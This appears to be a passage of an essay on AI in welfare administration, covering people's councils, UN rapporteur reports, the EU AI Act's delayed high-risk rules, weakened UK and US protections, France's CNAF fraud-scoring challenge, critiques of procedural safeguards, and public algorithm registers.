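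MR Online describes workers' councils and people's councils that would have the authority to set rules on AI in their workplaces and communities, and contrasts them with a wholesale rejection of AI. Ordinary consultation does not give participants this authority. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates about Smart Check, and Guo and Geiger report that the council's members objected, but the city went ahead with the pilot.

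McQuillan does not expect governments to hand over this power. *How can AI become a "machinery of the commons"?* argues that "none of the liberal mechanisms of regulation and reform" will support the change. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan says the matter is urgent because he thinks centralised, abstract government is easy to replace with AI. He cites the Department of Government Efficiency, which the second Trump administration set up. Rules written by central government offer little protection if the people running it are the threat.

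It is much less clear how a benefits office would run under this plan. Reboot's *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*, a sympathetic review of McQuillan's book, found the book's paths forward "vaguer" than the reviewers had hoped. Suppose a people's council suspends a fraud score while 1,000 claims are waiting. Staff could check every claim, which would delay them all, or check some at random, which would probably miss more fraud. They could also pay everyone first and check later. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit that way, and its later demands for repayment ruined families. McQuillan's essay on policymaking does not say which he would choose.

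It is difficult to provide care without sorting people into categories, because someone has to decide who qualifies for a disability benefit. A government can use fewer categories by making more benefits universal, as Norway does with child benefit. But Norway has also automated that payment, so reducing categories may conflict with reducing automation.

People's councils could also be harsh, as Washington's voters were on drug dealers in 1982. A local council might well vote for stricter checks on migrants, so minorities would need some protection, normally through law and courts.

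### What the UN experts asked governments to do

In October 2019 Philip Alston, an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council as special rapporteur on extreme poverty, reported to the General Assembly on the digital welfare state. He warned that governments were stumbling into a "digital welfare dystopia", in which they used technology to watch and punish poor people, often while cutting their benefits. He wanted governments to start by asking how technology could raise the living standards of the worst off, instead of how it could catch fraud, and he called for binding regulation of technology companies.

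Alston also submitted a brief to the court in the SyRI case. He wrote that the technology was "mobilized to target disproportionately those groups that are already more vulnerable" (quoted in Cath and Jansen, *Dutch Comfort*, 2021).

Tendayi Achiume, the special rapporteur on racism, published a report on race and digital technology in 2020. It cites Benjamin's work and rejects a "colour-blind" approach to regulation. International law on racial discrimination covers a policy's effects as well as its purpose, so an agency cannot excuse itself by showing that its software holds no data on race. Achiume called for compulsory racial equality assessments before public authorities adopt a system, and wanted marginalised groups to help design and carry out the assessments.

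Governments do not have to follow either report, but both keep the state responsible for paying benefits and deciding claims, so they avoid the gap in McQuillan's plan.

### The European Union's ban and its delayed rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Its ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Such a score is illegal if it leads to people being treated badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or badly out of proportion to what they did.

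The European Commission's guidelines give an example of prohibited social scoring in which a welfare agency uses a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media to estimate the risk of fraud. An agency that used only relevant data, such as the income declared on claims, would probably fall outside the ban, so most fraud detection would remain legal.

Systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits, count as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected.

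| Rule | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk rules for new benefit systems, including the rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for public authorities' older systems, if the design has not changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

An agency that introduces a high-risk system in November 2027 and does not change its design will have until August 2030 to comply, but one that introduces the system in mid-December 2027 must comply immediately. Agencies therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the system.

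Before first using a high-risk system, a public authority must assess its effect on fundamental rights. It must describe who will be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The 2026 amendments let the authority reuse parts of its data protection assessment. This saves work, but that assessment may contain little about discrimination. Amsterdam's assessments of Smart Check did not prevent its failure, which also suggests that the benefits of such assessments may be modest.

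The amendments make it easier to look for bias. Agencies that use AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they could not otherwise detect discrimination, provided they protect the data and delete it afterwards. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the new permission does not require agencies that only use someone else's system to do the same.

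The Act also does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging at all.

Equality bodies can request documents about a system through the national authorities that supervise AI. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that two years after the Act came into force, only a few countries had told the Commission which authority would be their point of contact.

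### Weaker protection in Britain and the United States

Britain has no general AI law, so claimants rely on data protection, equality and human rights law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed one of these protections. Previously, organisations could not use software alone to make significant decisions about people, except in a few situations, such as when legislation authorised it. The Act generally allows such decisions, although tighter limits remain for those based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must still inform people, let them challenge the decision and provide a human review on request.

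These safeguards apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. They would do little for an asylum claimant if an official relied on a faulty summary to decide the case. How widely the safeguards apply depends largely on how courts interpret "meaningfully". An official who has six minutes for a visa application is involved in the decision, but may not have time to question the application's green rating.

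The US government has retreated from enforcing the law on disparate impact. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include many state and county welfare services. Federal regulations extended the prohibition to policies with unjustified unequal effects. In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that individuals could not sue under those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

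In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning unequal effects regardless of intent. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. People can still sue over intentional discrimination, and some state laws and federal employment law still cover unequal effects. But Benjamin argues that technology can discriminate without malice. If a state's benefit software produced a racial gap like the one in federal tax audits, with no data on race and no sign of intent, claimants would now have few ways to challenge it in federal court.

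### The French case

France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, gives recipients a risk score and uses it to choose whom to check. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other groups asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They said the score rises if someone has a low income, lives in a poor neighbourhood, spends much of their income on rent, or works while receiving a disability allowance.

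Campaign groups in France argued that the CNAF, the family benefits agency, processes far more personal data than it needs and that its scoring discriminates. Unlike the claimants in the SyRI case, campaigners there had obtained the source code of earlier versions of the model and could object to particular factors.

The agency can reply that a score only starts a check, and that a member of staff decides what follows. These factors may also predict mistakes, since people on low incomes often receive benefits with complicated rules and their circumstances change often. Even if the score is accurate, the court must still decide whether accuracy can justify checking poor and disabled people more often because the state has made their benefits difficult to claim correctly.

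### When safeguards slow down help

All these legal remedies add procedure, and Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thinks too much procedure is a large part of what is wrong with government. Pahlka (2024) argues that sensible rules turn rigid as they pass down a hierarchy because each layer of officials interprets them more strictly to protect itself from blame. She calls this the "cascade of rigidity".

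Her main example is a US law on information security. It lists about 300 controls, and teams should pick the ones that suit their software. In practice, she writes, managers without technical knowledge insist on all 300, which can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing, so the software ends up less secure.

Pahlka feared the same for the safeguards in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which included public consultation, equity studies, appeals and a right to opt out. Making federal regulations through public consultation takes four years on average. When an earlier order required agencies to plan for racial equity, 21 of the 25 that researchers reviewed reported serious data problems, partly because of privacy law. She also noted that the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and that nobody needs a right to appeal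 against it. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before anyone could test her prediction.

Slow government hurts the groups the critics want to protect. Pahlka describes how the Department of Education lost track of 70,000 emails in which undocumented parents had sent proof of income for their children's student aid. It found them so late that some colleges could not offer the students aid in time for them to enrol. She blames rigid contracting and a lack of skilled staff, and proposes hiring people who understand how services work, giving them more discretion and judging them by results. She also accepts that AI needs some constraints.

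This is a serious objection to long checklists, but a weaker one to safeguards in general. Robodebt went ahead with too little legal scrutiny. Skilled staff can also pursue a bad goal efficiently, as when the US tax authority sent cheap audit letters to low-paid workers.

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, argues that software which saves officials work may pass that work on to the public, as Robodebt did when it left people to search for old payslips. Raso and Adelmant make a similar argument. An agency that counts only its own staff's hours will record this shift as greater efficiency. The report adds that the savings are often doubtful, and cites a British government evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot that found no evidence of higher productivity.

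### Rules that match the risk

In his report, Mackenzie-Gray Scott partly addresses Pahlka's complaint by calling for tasks to be treated differently depending on how much each varies and whether mistakes could interfere with human rights.

| | Mistakes unlikely to interfere with rights | Mistakes could interfere with rights |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | Suitable for AI | Feasible, but staff may stop checking a system that is usually right |
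| Varied tasks | Perhaps suitable for testing and improving a system | Unsuitable for AI |

Reading addresses on envelopes belongs in the top left of the table and summarising asylum interviews in the bottom right. Benefit payments are harder to place. Norway's child benefit and Robodebt both automated a routine task in which mistakes could do serious harm, yet Norway's system works well for most parents and Robodebt was a disaster. They differed in whether the rule was lawful and whether the data fitted the purpose, which the table does not show.

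For systems that go ahead, Mackenzie-Gray Scott makes eight proposals:

- Assess the effect on equality, privacy and human rights before a system is used.
- Make approval of high-risk systems expire unless it is renewed.
- Authorise each system only for stated uses.
- Audit algorithms regularly.
- Require agencies to report incidents.
- Write contracts that let agencies change suppliers.
- Develop open-source alternatives to commercial systems.
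- Create an independent regulator that answers to Parliament.

He also wants a serious discussion about which uses to prohibit by law. Expiry dates look especially useful for a system like the Dutch student grant profile, which stayed in use for a long time. But their value depends on the quality of the review before each renewal, and that agency's own review missed the indirect discrimination.

The proposals deliberately do not rely on individuals noticing errors and appealing, which is sensible given how few robodebts the external tribunals corrected. But someone whose benefit has stopped still needs a quick way to get it back, and no audit or regulator will provide that. In *AI in UK Public Services*, Chichet lists the ability to understand and challenge a system's role as one of four requirements for good governance. She also wants audits to measure administrative burden and how many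 eligible people fail to claim, which would reveal the shifted work that concerns Mackenzie-Gray Scott.

Parliament has not taken up the plan. A private member's bill on AI has stalled, although public bodies already hold more than 1,500 AI contracts worth a reported £3.35 billion.

### What public registers leave out

A less demanding reform is to publish a list of the AI systems an authority uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched such registers in September 2020, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them as a way to make AI a normal public service that citizens could watch over.

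Cath and Jansen were much less impressed. The two registers had eight entries between them, mostly on uncontroversial subjects such as library services, parking and complaints about public spaces, and none on welfare or policing. Entries were voluntary and covered only the cities' own systems, so Amsterdam's register left out police trials of face recognition in the city. While Cath and Jansen were writing, two Amsterdam entries disappeared from the register's homepage without a clear explanation. The pair called such limited openness "ethics theater", and objected that a register documents systems already in use without addressing whether a city needs them.

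They also thought the most sensitive systems were unlikely to appear in a register. Amsterdam has since done better than they expected, because its register now includes Smart Check, though only as a system the city no longer uses.

Britain has gone further by requiring central government departments to publish records of algorithms that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Chichet discusses the welfare department's use of machine learning to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, which people often need urgently. The department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, an average of about £570. It estimated fraud and error at between zero and £60 million, or up to 7.5 per cent of the money. This wide range makes it hard for the public to judge whether the checks are worth the delays they cause.

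The department says that it tests the model for fairness and that staff make the final decisions. But in December 2024, the *Guardian* reported that an internal assessment had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in who the model selected. The public learned of this through a freedom of information request by Public Law Project. Campaigners can use a register to work out which questions to ask, but it helps claimants much less if the department can leave out the results of its own tests.
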